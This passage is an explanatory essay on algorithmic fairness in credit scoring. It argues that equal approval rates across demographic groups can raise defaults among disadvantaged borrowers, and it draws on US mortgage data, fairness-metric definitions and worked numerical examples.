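# Why equal approval rates fail as a fairness rule for loans when default rates differ

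## What equal approval rates require, and the argument against them

Equal approval rates is a fairness rule that requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every demographic group. If 70% of the men who apply get a loan, 70% of the women who apply must get one too. Researchers who study fairness in automated decisions also call the rule independence, demographic parity or statistical parity. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021) catalogues 22 techniques for building fairness into a scoring model, and most of them aim at equal approval rates.

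The same three authors think the rule is wrong for loans because a loan, unlike a place at a university, can leave the person who gets it worse off. If the members of one group are less likely to repay, a lender that approves equal shares will give that group more loans that end in default, and those defaults may hurt the people the rule should help. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the particular loans and borrowers.

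### How a credit score becomes a decision

A lender begins with records of past customers. Each record holds some features of the customer (income, existing debts, number of accounts, late payments and so on) and an outcome: the customer repaid or defaulted. Default means failure to repay as agreed, which in most of the data in this debate means a payment 90 or more days late. The lender fits a statistical model to the records. When a new applicant arrives, the model turns the applicant's features into a predicted repayment probability, which Kozodoi and colleagues write as

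s(X) = P(y = 1 | X)

that is, the chance that the applicant repays (y = 1) given the features X. The lender then picks a cutoff, approves everyone above it and refuses everyone else. Those who get a loan go on to repay or default. Nobody finds out what a refused applicant would have done, which is awkward, because some of the definitions below depend on it.

The cutoff depends mostly on how much the lender loses on a default compared with what it earns on a repaid loan. Suppose a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns. A loan to someone with repayment probability s then earns s × 1 on average and loses (1 − s) × 4, so the lender breaks even at s = 0.8. A lender that cares only about profit uses this single cutoff for every group and approves everyone above 80%.

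A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, divided into three bands with repayment probabilities of 95%, 85% and 70%. Group B has 500, 400 and 100 people in the three bands, and group A has 200, 400 and 400. The probabilities are accurate for both groups, so 70% of the people in each group's lowest band would repay. With a cutoff of 80%, the lender approves 900 people in group B and 600 in group A. Here, the "disadvantaged group" is the one with the lower approval rate when the lender applies one cutoff to everyone, which is group A.

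### Four definitions of a fair approval

As a formula, equal approval rates looks like this:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

The hypothetical lender breaks the rule because it approves 60% of group A and 90% of group B. It could comply by approving 300 more people in group A, refusing 300 more in group B, or doing some of each. All of these options satisfy the formula equally well.

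The formula also covers only people who apply. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the standard textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, points out that approval rates would not change if a bank discouraged a random half of one group's would-be applicants from applying. If a bank offers several products, the rule applies to each of them. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) gives the example of three credit tiers, from a micro-loan to a premium line, where the same share of every group has to end up in each tier. The same paper distinguishes the rule from a weaker one, conditional demographic parity, under which applicants with the same credit score must have the same chance of approval. A single cutoff always meets the weaker rule, but it meets the full rule only if the same share of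 each group scores above the cutoff.

The defence of the full rule in *Relative notions of fairness* is based on the assumption that individual differences in ability and ambition cancel out across whole groups. The conclusion is that the benefits and burdens of decisions should fall equally on groups on average. The groups that deserve most attention are those whose present position probably reflects past injustice.

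Separation is the rule that error rates are equal across groups, both among people who would repay and among people who would default:

P(approved | outcome, group A) = P(approved | outcome, group B), for both outcomes

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a rule called equalized odds. It requires a lender to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in both groups, and to do the same for applicants who would default. One attraction of the rule is that a lender who could predict repayment perfectly, and approved exactly the people who will repay, would satisfy it. That lender would break equal approval rates whenever the groups repay at different rates.

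Equal opportunity, from the same paper, is the weaker form that looks only at people who would repay:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

One test requires a lender to approve the same share of the people who would repay in each group, though the lender may treat the two groups' future defaulters differently. The invented lender fails this test, approving 815 of the 885 people in group B who would repay (92%) but only 530 of the 810 in group A (65%).

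Sufficiency turns the question round and starts from the lender's verdict. A given score should imply the same chance of repayment in each group:

P(repays | score, group A) = P(repays | score, group B)

If seven in ten people with a certain score repay in group B, then seven in ten people with that score repay in group A. Kozodoi and colleagues note that most learning algorithms roughly meet this condition without any special constraint, provided the model can infer an applicant's group from the other features. Replacing "score" with "approved" in the formula gives a different requirement, that approved borrowers repay at the same rate in both groups. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, explain that a single cutoff will generally violate this requirement even when the score is perfectly accurate within each group. (They also require equal repayment chances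 among the people the lender refuses, while many authors consider only approvals.) For example, the invented lender's scores mean the same thing in both groups, but more than half of its approved borrowers in group B come from the top band, compared with a third in group A. As a result, 91% of approved borrowers in group B repay, compared with 88% in group A.

The table shows the lender's figures. The last column shows the result if the lender makes the approval rates equal by lending to 300 more people in group A.

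| | Group B, single cutoff | Group A, single cutoff | Group A, equal approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of 1,000 | 900 | 600 | 900 |
| Share approved among those who would repay | 92% | 65% | 91% |
| Share approved among those who would default | 74% | 37% | 84% |
| Share of approved borrowers who repay | 91% | 88% | 82% |
| Loans that end in default | 85 | 70 | 160 |

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when groups repay at different rates and prediction is imperfect, no informative score meets any two of independence, separation and sufficiency. The proof for equal approval rates and separation is short. A group's approval rate is p × t + (1 − p) × f, where p is the share of the group that would repay, t is the approval rate among those people, and f is the approval rate among people who would default. If t and f are the same in both groups, the two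 approval rates differ by the gap in p multiplied by (t − f). That product is zero only if t equals f, which means the lender approves future defaulters as readily as everyone else and its score is useless. Researchers on educational and employment tests found versions of this result in the 1970s. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved the versions that started the modern debate, after a public quarrel in 2016 over a score that US courts used to predict reoffending.

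The conflict matters less in practice when the groups' repayment rates are closer. The invented groups repay at 81% and 88.5%. If their lender met separation with t − f at 0.25, its approval rates would differ by about two percentage points. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise report that several criteria can hold approximately at once.

### The argument in five steps

Kozodoi and colleagues argue against equal approval rates, beginning with the two mistakes lenders can make. A lender can refuse an applicant who would have repaid, and that applicant misses a chance to improve their social and economic position. It can also lend to an applicant who cannot repay, and that applicant ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow later.

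1. The ability to repay can have a different distribution in each group.
2. If it does, and the lender approves the same share of each group, one group will have more defaults.
3. For the client, a default can be worse than a refusal.
4. The group with more defaults is typically the historically disadvantaged one.
5. So the extra loans might worsen that group's finances in the long term, and the rule can widen the gap that its supporters want to close.

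Only step 2 is arithmetic, and its wording is slightly too strong. The share of borrowers who default is one minus their average repayment probability. Equal approval rates therefore produce more defaults in group A whenever the approved part of group A has a lower average than the approved part of group B. At an approval rate of 90%, the invented lender gets 160 defaults in one group and 85 in the other. If it approves only 20% of each group, it lends to nobody outside the 95% band, and the default rates are identical, although the groups as a whole are as different as before. Whether the default rates differ therefore depends on the approval rate and the shape of the two distributions. The calculation also assumes that the scores are accurate. If they understate how well group A repays, fewer of the extra borrowers will default than the lender expects.

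Steps 1 and 4 are factual claims that a lender with good records can check for its own customers. Both are hedged ("can", "typically"), and the argument includes no figures for step 4.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is too weak as stated. Hardly anyone would deny that a default *can* be worse than a refusal, but the conclusion depends on how much worse it is. Of the 300 extra borrowers in group A, 210 repay and 90 default. If refusing a borrower who would repay does exactly as much harm as the loan would have done good, the group loses on balance only when a default does more than 210/90, or about 2.3, times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. If a default is twice as bad as a refusal, step 3 is true, but group A still comes out ahead. The general threshold is s/(1 − s), where s is the average repayment probability of the extra borrowers. It falls to 1 when only half of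 them repay, and in that case step 3 would be enough. Borrowers therefore have their own break-even point, and there is no reason to expect it to match the lender's 80%.

Finding the ratio is partly empirical, since researchers can observe debts and credit records, but it also takes some judgement about how a ruined credit record compares with a business that never opened.

Step 5 is a forecast. It depends on the earlier steps being true and on some account of what happens to borrowers afterwards, since a person who repays builds a record that helps with the next application. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call for research on the long-term effects of different fairness rules. Their own experiments measure lenders' profits and prediction quality, not borrowers' finances.

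They prefer separation, which lets approval rates differ between groups. They say it would be the wrong choice if approval were always the better outcome for the applicant, as they take it to be in college admissions. The dispute is about whether approval can harm the applicant. If loans never harmed borrowers, the only argument left against equal approval rates would be the cost to the lender.

### Where the argument comes from

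In *The more the merrier*, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) needed a fairness measure for a test of credit-scoring methods. They dismiss equal approval rates in two sentences, citing only Kozodoi and colleagues. They write that enforcing the rule "would exacerbate discrimination rather than solving it", where the original had "can". They also change the comparison in step 3, writing that a default is worse for the client than for the institution. That may well be true, but it doesn't help an applicant choose between a risky loan and no loan. They omit step 4, about which group has the defaults.

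Kozodoi and colleagues cite the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan for the point that repayment ability can differ between groups, and Hardt and colleagues for the claim that loans to people who cannot repay might worsen their finances. Kozodoi and colleagues cite no source for step 3.

Hardt and colleagues do reject equal approval rates, for two reasons they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a lender can satisfy the rule by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without ill will, for example when the lender has little data on one of the groups. Second, if default rates differ by group, the rule prevents a lender from acting on even a perfect prediction of who will default. Neither reason concerns what a default does to the borrower. In their study of credit scores, the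 lender bears the cost of a bad loan. They even discuss a rule that makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans. They describe groups that the score classifies poorly as "treated better" under that rule, at the company's expense, which is close to the opposite of step 3.

The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* gives further support to steps 1 and 5 of the argument, but not where the argument most needs it. The chapter warns that equality in the short term does not always lead to equality in the long term, citing theoretical work by Lydia Liu and colleagues. It adds that groups may not value a resource equally. For example, advertisements may help wealthier people find things to buy, while advertisements for payday loans prey on the insecurity of poorer people. It also considers the view that decision makers should discount the effects of past injustice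 on an applicant. Taken to its conclusion, that view could lead a bank to approve a large loan for someone unable to repay it, a kind of result the chapter calls extreme.

The chapter leans against step 3. It holds that unjust denial is much more serious than overly lenient treatment in most domains. The passage is part of a discussion of predictive decisions "such as lending", although its worked example is bail. Lending could be an exception, and there is a decent reason to think it is, since a person released on bail, unlike a borrower, has no debt to pay off afterwards. But establishing this requires evidence about borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues reason only from how credit works, which shows that lenient lending can harm borrowers but not how much.

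Anyone judging the rule for an actual loan portfolio therefore has to measure how far default rates differ between the groups, calculate the extra defaults, and work out how the extra loans affect borrowers' credit. They also have to weigh the harm of a default against the harm of a refusal and track what happens when the borrowers next apply for a loan. Finally, they have to compare the other rules a lender could adopt and find out which of them the law allows.

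## Measuring how far default rates differ between groups

The argument against equal approval rates starts from the claim that groups can differ in their ability to repay. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) followed 39.3 million mortgages for two years each. They found that 8.3% of Black borrowers defaulted, compared with 5.5% of Hispanic, 2.3% of White and 1.8% of Asian borrowers.

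Those percentages cover only people who got a mortgage. A lender considering equal approval rates also needs to know about the people it currently turns away, since some of them would become borrowers. Their default rate may be quite different, which causes most of the difficulty in measuring the gap between groups.

### Defaults and denials in US mortgages

US lenders must report almost every mortgage application to the government, along with the applicant's race and the lender's decision. Elzayn and colleagues used a confidential version of these reports, with 211.8 million approved or denied applications from 2004 to 2023. The reports don't show whether borrowers repaid, so the researchers matched approved loans made up to 2021 to the records of companies that collect mortgage payments, using the date, amount, ZIP code and a few other details. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower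 fell 90 or more days behind within 24 months. The payment records cover about two-thirds of the market, and the Philadelphia Fed, the regional central bank where three of the four authors work, warns that they may not represent the whole market.

The default rate of Black borrowers was between 2 and 13 percentage points above that of White borrowers, depending on the year. The gap grew sharply in the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and again in the pandemic of 2020. A lender that measures its own gap in a good year will probably underestimate how large it would be in a recession.

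*The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data* (García and Garriga, 2026) gives more recent denial rates, for home purchases only. In 2024 lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants, 21.0% of Hispanic applicants, 12.1% of White applicants and 10.1% of Asian applicants. The gap between Black and White applicants was between 12.8 and 15.6 percentage points every year from 2018. Among applicants to the same lender with similar recorded finances, the gap was still 7.8 points. The public data leave out credit scores, so part of that gap may reflect differences in risk.

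Lenders approve Black and Hispanic applicants less often, and the borrowers they do approve from these groups default more often. Lenders might seem too strict with these groups if judged by denials, and too lenient if judged by defaults. Elzayn and colleagues applied six definitions of fairness to the same market to test whether they led to the same conclusion.

| Measure | What it compares | Result for Black applicants, relative to White applicants |
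|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (equal approval rates) | Denial rates among all applicants | Denied more often, in every state |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among all borrowers | Default more often, in every state |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borrowers who only just got a loan | Default more often |
| Equalized odds (separation) | Approvals among people who repaid, and among people who defaulted | Fewer approvals among those who repaid; about the same among those who defaulted |
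| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates among applicants with the same recorded features | Denied more often, by an amount that depends on the method |
| Representativeness | A group's share of approvals and its share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly over-represented among approvals |

Predictive parity is sufficiency measured only among approved applicants. Separation was harder to measure because doing so requires the outcomes of people the lender refused. The researchers therefore studied people who applied to several lenders and eventually took out a loan. Among those who repaid, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely to have had all their applications approved. Among those who defaulted, about 15% of each group had had all their applications approved.

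Conditional statistical parity was the least robust of the six. The unexplained difference in denials shrank as the researchers accounted for credit scores, debts and the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, and their largest estimate was more than six times their smallest. It isn't obvious which estimate is right, because leaving out a relevant feature can make a fair lender look biased, and including a feature that stands in for race can hide real bias.

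The results for people who repaid suggest that Black applicants who would repay have a harder time getting a mortgage. The marginal outcome test and representativeness suggest that lenders apply a slightly looser standard to Black applicants. Both can be true of the same lenders because the measures cover different applicants. The marginal outcome test is the most relevant to equal approval rates.

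### Average borrowers and marginal borrowers

A marginal borrower is the last person a lender approves at its cutoff, and this person's risk can differ greatly from the average. The invented lender from the previous section uses a single cutoff, so the riskiest borrowers it approves in both groups have a 15% chance of default. But 11.7% of all approved borrowers in group A default, compared with 9.4% in group B, because fewer of group A's borrowers come from the safest band. Elzayn and colleagues work through a similar case in which one cutoff results in average default rates of one in six for one group and one in five for the other.

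Now suppose the lender relaxes its rule for group B alone and approves 50 of the 100 people in that group's lowest band, where 30% default. The lender now accepts a 30% risk of default from group B but no more than 15% from group A. These marginal default rates show that group A faces the stricter standard. Someone looking only at average default rates might conclude the opposite, because group B's rises to 10.5% but stays below group A's 11.7%.

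To find marginal borrowers, Elzayn and colleagues looked for people who had submitted two nearly identical applications and had one approved and the other denied. Picking people with middling credit scores would not have worked, because Black borrowers default more often than White borrowers at every score. The reports contain no names, so the researchers used an algorithm to group similar applications. They could check the grouping because nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same house. If the grouped applications belonged to different people, many groups would contain two completed loans. On this basis they estimate that more than 92% of the groups represent one person.

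Marginal Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than marginal White borrowers. For Black borrowers, this held in all but one of the states plotted in the paper, although some of those states had very few suitable applicants. The paper gives several possible explanations and doesn't choose between them. Lenders may be deliberately trying to approve more minority applicants. They may be using models that leave out race and underestimate the risk of Black applicants. Or they may be considering things besides the chance of default that affect a loan's profit.

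Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used a different method to measure default rates among marginal borrowers. US regulators periodically examine whether banks meet the credit needs of poorer areas, and banks tend to lend more in those areas shortly before an examination. The extra loans go to people the bank would otherwise have refused, so dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the marginal default rate. Using credit records from 2009 to 2017, Blattner and Nelson estimated this rate at 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for other borrowers, which they treat as approximately equal.

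This result is milder than the one from Philadelphia, but the samples differ enough that both could be right. Blattner and Nelson studied people refinancing a mortgage in lower-income areas and grouped all minorities together. If lenders were demanding a lower risk of default from minority applicants, we would expect marginal minority borrowers to default less often than other marginal borrowers, and neither study finds this. These results don't rule out unfair treatment of applicants further from the cutoff, or of people whom lenders discourage from applying.

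The difference between average and marginal default rates also matters for the cost of equal approval rates. A lender that approves more people in group A must accept applicants riskier than its current marginal borrower, so the group's average default rate understates the default rate on the new loans. Blattner and Nelson found that marginal borrowers defaulted between 1 and 6 percentage points more often than the average borrower in their own group.

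### Applicants whose repayment nobody sees

A lender can observe whether marginal borrowers repay, but not whether refused applicants would have repaid, so refusals can hide much of the difference in default rates between groups. In the invented example, 19% of group A and 11.5% of group B would default if everyone got a loan, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Among approved borrowers the gap is only 2.2 points, because the lender has turned away 400 risky applicants from group A and 100 from group B. A lender that used the smaller gap would badly underestimate the effect of approving equal shares.

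The gap in default rates among borrowers can also overstate the gap among applicants. This happens when a lender is bad at picking out the safe applicants in group A, so its borrowers from that group default more often than better-chosen borrowers would have.

One remedy is to look at whether refused applicants repay their other debts. More than 90% of the mortgage applicants in Blattner and Nelson's data had at least one other loan or credit card. The researchers counted applicants as defaulting if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Among people who did get a mortgage, these defaults were closely related to mortgage defaults, which gives some reason to trust the method. It is still a substitute for mortgage defaults, because a family that keeps up with its credit card might not have managed a mortgage too, and people often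 fall behind on a card while still paying their mortgage.

### The credit-score data behind the simulations

Simulations of fair lending need a full distribution of credit scores for each group, with a default rate at each score. The mortgage studies don't provide these data, so most simulations take them from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Hardt and colleagues used the same data in their study of credit scores.

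The Board obtained the June 2003 credit records of 301,536 people from TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies. It obtained updated records in December 2004, which gave it 18 months of repayment to observe. Credit records do not include race, so the Board matched people to their applications for Social Security cards. Before 1981, those forms offered only "White", "Black" and "Other", so the Board used a statistical model to estimate how earlier applicants would have answered the later question, which had more options.

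The Federal Reserve Board converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100, so a score of 50 marks the middle of the population. On TransUnion's own score, the averages were 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic White people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. In the sample, 52.6% of Black people were in the bottom fifth of the ranking, compared with 16.3% of White people. Within every group, people with higher scores defaulted less.

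The default rate in these data depends on what counts as a default. The Board used five definitions, all based on payments at least 90 days late or something equally serious. The broadest covers trouble with any account, old or new, and includes unpaid bills sent to a collection agency. By that definition, 28% of people defaulted. The narrowest covers only newly opened accounts and excludes types that tend to appear in the records only after they go wrong, such as medical bills. By that definition, 3.4% of accounts defaulted. Among Black people, the default rate was 65.9% counting any account and 21.7% counting only new accounts, including the types that the narrowest definition excludes.

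Falling behind on any of one's debts over 18 months is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan. A simulation of a lending rule that treats the first as the chance of the second will predict too many defaults, and the error will be largest in percentage points for the group with the most existing debt problems. The default rate on new loans is also limited, because it covers only people to whom a lender chose to give credit. In the bottom fifth of scores, the Board estimated that 52.7% of all accounts, old and new, would go bad within 18 months, but only 16.1% of newly opened ones did. Part of the difference is that some older accounts were already in decline, and part is probably that lenders picked the better risks among people with poor scores.

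The data are also more than twenty years old and predate the financial crisis and the mortgage rules that followed it. They cover a single 18-month period, so they can't be used to measure how the gap changes with the economy. About 20% of the people in the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts, so a simulation based on scores leaves them out. Lenders often disagree most about these applicants.

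The published curves are also aggregated. They give the share of each group below each score and the default rate at that score, but do not link an individual's score to the size, type or interest rate of a loan. A researcher can use them to estimate how many people in each group pass a cutoff, but not whether a given person would have repaid a smaller or cheaper loan. Results from these curves are best read as illustrations of how a rule works, and a lender with its own records should prefer those records.

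### Errors that distort the gap

Thin credit files are one source of error. Someone with two accounts and a short history gives a scoring model little data, so the score is noisy, meaning it may greatly overstate or understate the person's risk. Using a dataset covering 50 million people, Blattner and Nelson measured how well a widely used score, VantageScore 3.0, ranks people who will repay above people who will default. By this measure, the score was 7% less accurate for minority mortgage applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the lowest-income quarter of applicants than for the rest.

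They then tried to fix the problem with better modelling, but training a separate model for each group made almost no difference, and neither did giving the groups equal weight in the training data. The problem was mostly in the files. On the accuracy measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Such differences in the files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap between minority and other applicants. Most of the remaining gap was among people with no previous default, perhaps because their incomes are less stable or some of their missed payments never reach the credit agencies. Adding records of payday loans did not help.

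If a lender's score is noisier for one group than another, it can create a gap in default rates between groups that are equally risky. For example, suppose 10% of applicants in each of two groups would default, and the lender approves half of each group. If its score ranks one group perfectly and the other no better than chance, nobody it approves in the first group will default, but 10% of those it approves in the second will. Real scores differ far less in accuracy between groups, but some of the recorded gap could arise in the same way.

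It is unlikely that all of it does. Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending that separates noise in the score from differences in underlying risk. They estimate that the standard deviation of the noise is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants, and that these applicants also have a higher average risk of default. When they made the scores equally precise in the model but left the underlying risks unchanged, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which removed about half of the difference in approval rates. Nearly half of the increase came from approving people the lender had wrongly refused.

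Past discrimination might also have affected the data that scoring models learn from. If lenders once refused good applicants from group A, the data will contain fewer records of people in that group repaying, and those people will have had less chance to build a credit history. Blattner and Nelson describe how unequal access to credit in one period can lead to unequal information in the next. A model trained on such records might underestimate how well group A repays. If this were true of Black borrowers in the US, they would default less often than other borrowers with the same score.

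Studies have found that Black borrowers default more often than their credit scores predict. In the Federal Reserve Board's 2003 sample, 21.7% of Black people defaulted on a new account, compared with the 18.3% expected from their scores. Elzayn and colleagues found the same pattern in mortgages, both with ordinary credit scores and with their own machine-learning model, which used many more features but not race. These comparisons include only people who had credit, so they don't show how well refused applicants would have repaid. Noise in the scores may also explain part of the gap. In simulations by Blattner and Nelson, groups with different underlying risks defaulted at different rates at the same score, even though the score was not biased against anyone.

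Scores do seem too low for other groups. Recent immigrants in the 2003 sample defaulted less than their scores implied, and on the narrowest definition their default rate was more than 25% below the prediction. The Board attributes this to short US credit histories, which make experienced adults look like young borrowers. Whether a group's scores are too low is worth checking carefully, because a theorem on underestimated scores bears on whether extra loans help or harm its members.

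Errors in recording race can hide part of the gap. When the Federal Reserve Board replaced people's own answers with the racial make-up of the block where they lived, the difference in average score between Black and White people fell from 28.4 points to 15.1. Many lenders do not know their customers' race and have to estimate it from names and addresses, so the gap they measure is likely to be too small.

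### Causes that make the gap real but unjust

Correcting these errors would not eliminate the gap, and some of what remains may have unjust causes, such as the terms of the loans. If a lender charges Black borrowers more, their monthly payments are higher and they have less money left to cover an unexpected expense or a drop in income. The lender would then be helping to cause the defaults it uses to justify refusing people.

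The Federal Reserve Board used the 2003 data to test whether worse loan terms help explain Black borrowers' higher default rates. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than White borrowers in every loan category where the Board could estimate them, though some differences were small, and they borrowed more often from finance companies. But loan terms explained virtually none of the difference in defaults between Black and White borrowers with the same credit score. This is fairly strong evidence against that explanation, but it has two limitations. The Board had to estimate interest rates from payment records, which do not fully capture upfront fees. It also compared people with equal scores, and expensive loans in the past may already have lowered some of those scores.

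Recent mortgage interest rates do not suggest a large effect either. García and Garriga report that the median rate for Black borrowers was 0.12 to 0.13 percentage points higher than for White borrowers from 2018 to 2022, and slightly lower in 2023 and 2024. On a 30-year loan of $300,000, the 2018 to 2022 difference is roughly $24 a month. But these medians don't cover the expensive mortgages of the mid-2000s, when many of the loans in the Philadelphia study were made.

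Income and wealth are more promising explanations. Among borrowers in the Philadelphia study, median income was $64,000 for Black households and $80,000 for White ones. Elzayn and colleagues note that redlining (refusing loans in particular neighbourhoods) and covenants that barred Black families from buying certain homes contributed to today's differences in wealth. After a job loss, a household without savings can miss several payments that a wealthier one would have made. Earlier research cited by Blattner and Nelson found that minority workers' earnings are also more exposed to recessions, which fits how the default gap widened in 2007–2008 and 2020.

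The available data explain only part of this. In the 2003 sample, the difference in average score between Black and White people fell from 28.3 points to 18.7 once the Board adjusted for age, marital status and estimated income. Comparing people in the same neighbourhoods brought it down to 13.4. The Board had no information on individuals' wealth, employment or education, so the remaining difference does not show an effect of race itself.

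A customer with no savings is equally likely to miss a payment whether the cause is bad luck or a bank's refusal to lend to her grandparents. The cause may still affect what lenders or governments owe her, which matters when choosing between rules, but it is no reason to use a lower default rate when calculating expected defaults.

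## Calculating the extra defaults that equal approval rates produce

Once a lender has estimated how likely the applicants in each group are to repay, it can calculate how many more defaults equal approval rates would cause. The number depends on the common approval rate and on which applicants get the extra loans. The calculation is easiest if the lender ranks each group's applicants by repayment probability and approves them from the top down until it reaches the required share.

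Approving each group's applicants from the highest score down is also the most profitable way to follow the rule. Suppose a lender approves someone in group A with a 60% chance of repaying and refuses another member with an 80% chance. Swapping the two raises the lender's expected profit without changing the group's approval rate. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) proves that this method also gives the group the best average outcome at any approval rate, provided that people with higher scores gain more from a loan. If the scores are accurate, the default rates below are therefore the lowest a lender can achieve at each approval rate.

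### The default rate among the top applicants

Let s(u) be the repayment probability of the applicant at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the safest person in the group to 1 for the riskiest. If the lender approves the top share b, the default rate among the people it approves is one minus their average repayment probability:

D(b) = 1 − (1/b) ∫₀ᵇ s(u) du

Subtracting group B's default rate from group A's gives

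D_A(b) − D_B(b) = (1/b) ∫₀ᵇ [s_B(u) − s_A(u)] du

The second formula can be read as pairing each approved person in A with the person at the same rank in B. The difference in default rates is the average gap in repayment probability across these pairs. If A's repayment probability is lower at every rank, every pair adds to the difference, and A's default rate is higher whatever share the lender approves.

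Liu and colleagues use a closely related condition, called CDF domination, as a strict definition of a disadvantaged group. It holds when, for any cutoff, a smaller share of A than of B scores above it. A lender can check this by plotting the cumulative distribution of scores for each group. It doesn't need to know which features produced each person's score. Wilms and Heitz (2026) show in *Fairness vs Performance* that the distribution of repayment probabilities in each group is enough to work out the best available combinations of profit and fairness.

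As the earlier example with three score bands showed, groups with different overall default rates can have the same default rate among approved borrowers. The overall rate, D(1), includes people any sensible lender would refuse. Suppose the safest 60% of each group repay with probability 0.9, and the weakest 40% repay with probability 0.8 in B and 0.5 in A. If everyone got a loan, 14% of B and 26% of A would default. But if the lender approves only the safest 60% of each group, the default rate is 10% in both. The rates differ only when the lender approves more than 60%. At an approval rate of 80%, 12.5% of B's borrowers default, compared with 20% of A's.

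The group with the higher overall default rate can even have the lower default rate among approved borrowers. If everyone in B has an 80% chance of repaying, while half of A has a 98% chance and the other half 50%, the overall default rate is 26% in A and 20% in B. But if a lender approved half of each group, starting with the safest applicants, 2% of its borrowers in A would default, compared with 20% in B. This example is artificial, but a milder reversal could occur wherever a group with a high average default rate includes many very safe applicants.

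### A worked example with five score bands

A hypothetical lender has 4,000 applicants from group B and 1,000 from group A. It earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 3 units on each default, so it breaks even on borrowers who have a 75% chance of repaying.

| Repayment probability | Applicants in B | Applicants in A | Lender's average profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1,200 | 100 | 0.80 |
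| 0.90 | 1,200 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 250 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 480 | 250 | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | 320 | 200 | −1.40 |

With a single cutoff at 0.75, the lender approves the top three bands. In B it approves 3,200 people (80%), of whom 340 (10.6%) default. In A it approves 550 people (55%), of whom 75 (13.6%) default.

The lender then raises A's approval rate to 80% and leaves B's unchanged. It makes 250 more loans, all to people in the 0.60 band, of whom 150 repay and 100 default. Group A now has 175 defaults among 800 borrowers, a rate of 21.9%. The lender's profit on A falls from 250 to 100, because it earns 150 on the new loans that are repaid and loses 300 on those that default.

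Someone who applied A's existing default rate of 13.6% to the new loans would have predicted only 34 defaults. If the scores were too low, and people in A's 0.60 band actually repaid 70% of the time, there would be 75 defaults.

Equal approval rates greatly help the people in A who would repay. Under the single cutoff, the lender approves 475 of these 705 people (67%), compared with 87% of those in B who would repay. Equal approval rates raise A's figure to 89%, slightly above B's. Hardt and colleagues found a similar reversal in their study of US credit scores. Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than other groups under a single cutoff, but an easier time under equal approval rates.

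In the five-band example, the lender earns 1,940 under equal approval rates, or 93% of the 2,090 it earned under the single cutoff. Hardt and colleagues found a much larger drop in profit when they modelled a lender that breaks even at a repayment probability of 82% and serves four racial groups. That lender would keep only 69.8% of the maximum profit under equal approval rates, compared with 99.3% under a single cutoff.

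But the 69.8% figure would be a poor forecast for a lender, because it counts a default on any of a person's accounts. At a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted on some account, while the chance of default on a new loan was about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it made the differences between fairness rules easier to see.

### How high the common rate will be

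The example so far assumed that the lender would raise A's approval rate to B's. Approving 55% of both groups, or 10%, would also satisfy the rule. The table below gives the results at several shared rates. The last column is for a lender with 1,000 applicants from each group and the same mix of scores within each group.

| Common approval rate | Default rate in A | Default rate in B | Profit if A is a fifth of applicants | Profit if the groups are equal in size |
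|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 400 | 160 |
| 30% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 1,160 | 440 |
| 55% | 13.6% | 7.3% | 1,810 | 640 |
| 60% | 15.8% | 7.5% | 1,900 | 640 |
| 80% | 21.9% | 10.6% | 1,940 | 560 |
| 100% | 29.5% | 18.1% | 924 | 96 |

When A is a fifth of applicants, 80% is the most profitable common approval rate. Between 60% and 80%, each increase of one percentage point adds 40 people from B's 0.80 band, who earn the lender 8 in total, and 10 people from A's 0.60 band, who lose it 6, so profit rises by 2. Above 80%, the new borrowers in both groups lose the lender money.

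When the groups are equal in size, the same increase adds 10 people from each group. The lender gains 2 on B and loses 6 on A, so it earns more by stopping at 60%. Between 55% and 60%, the gain on B equals the loss on A, so all rates in that range are equally profitable.

Liu and colleagues prove the general condition. The lender should keep raising the common rate as long as

g_A × u_A + g_B × u_B > 0

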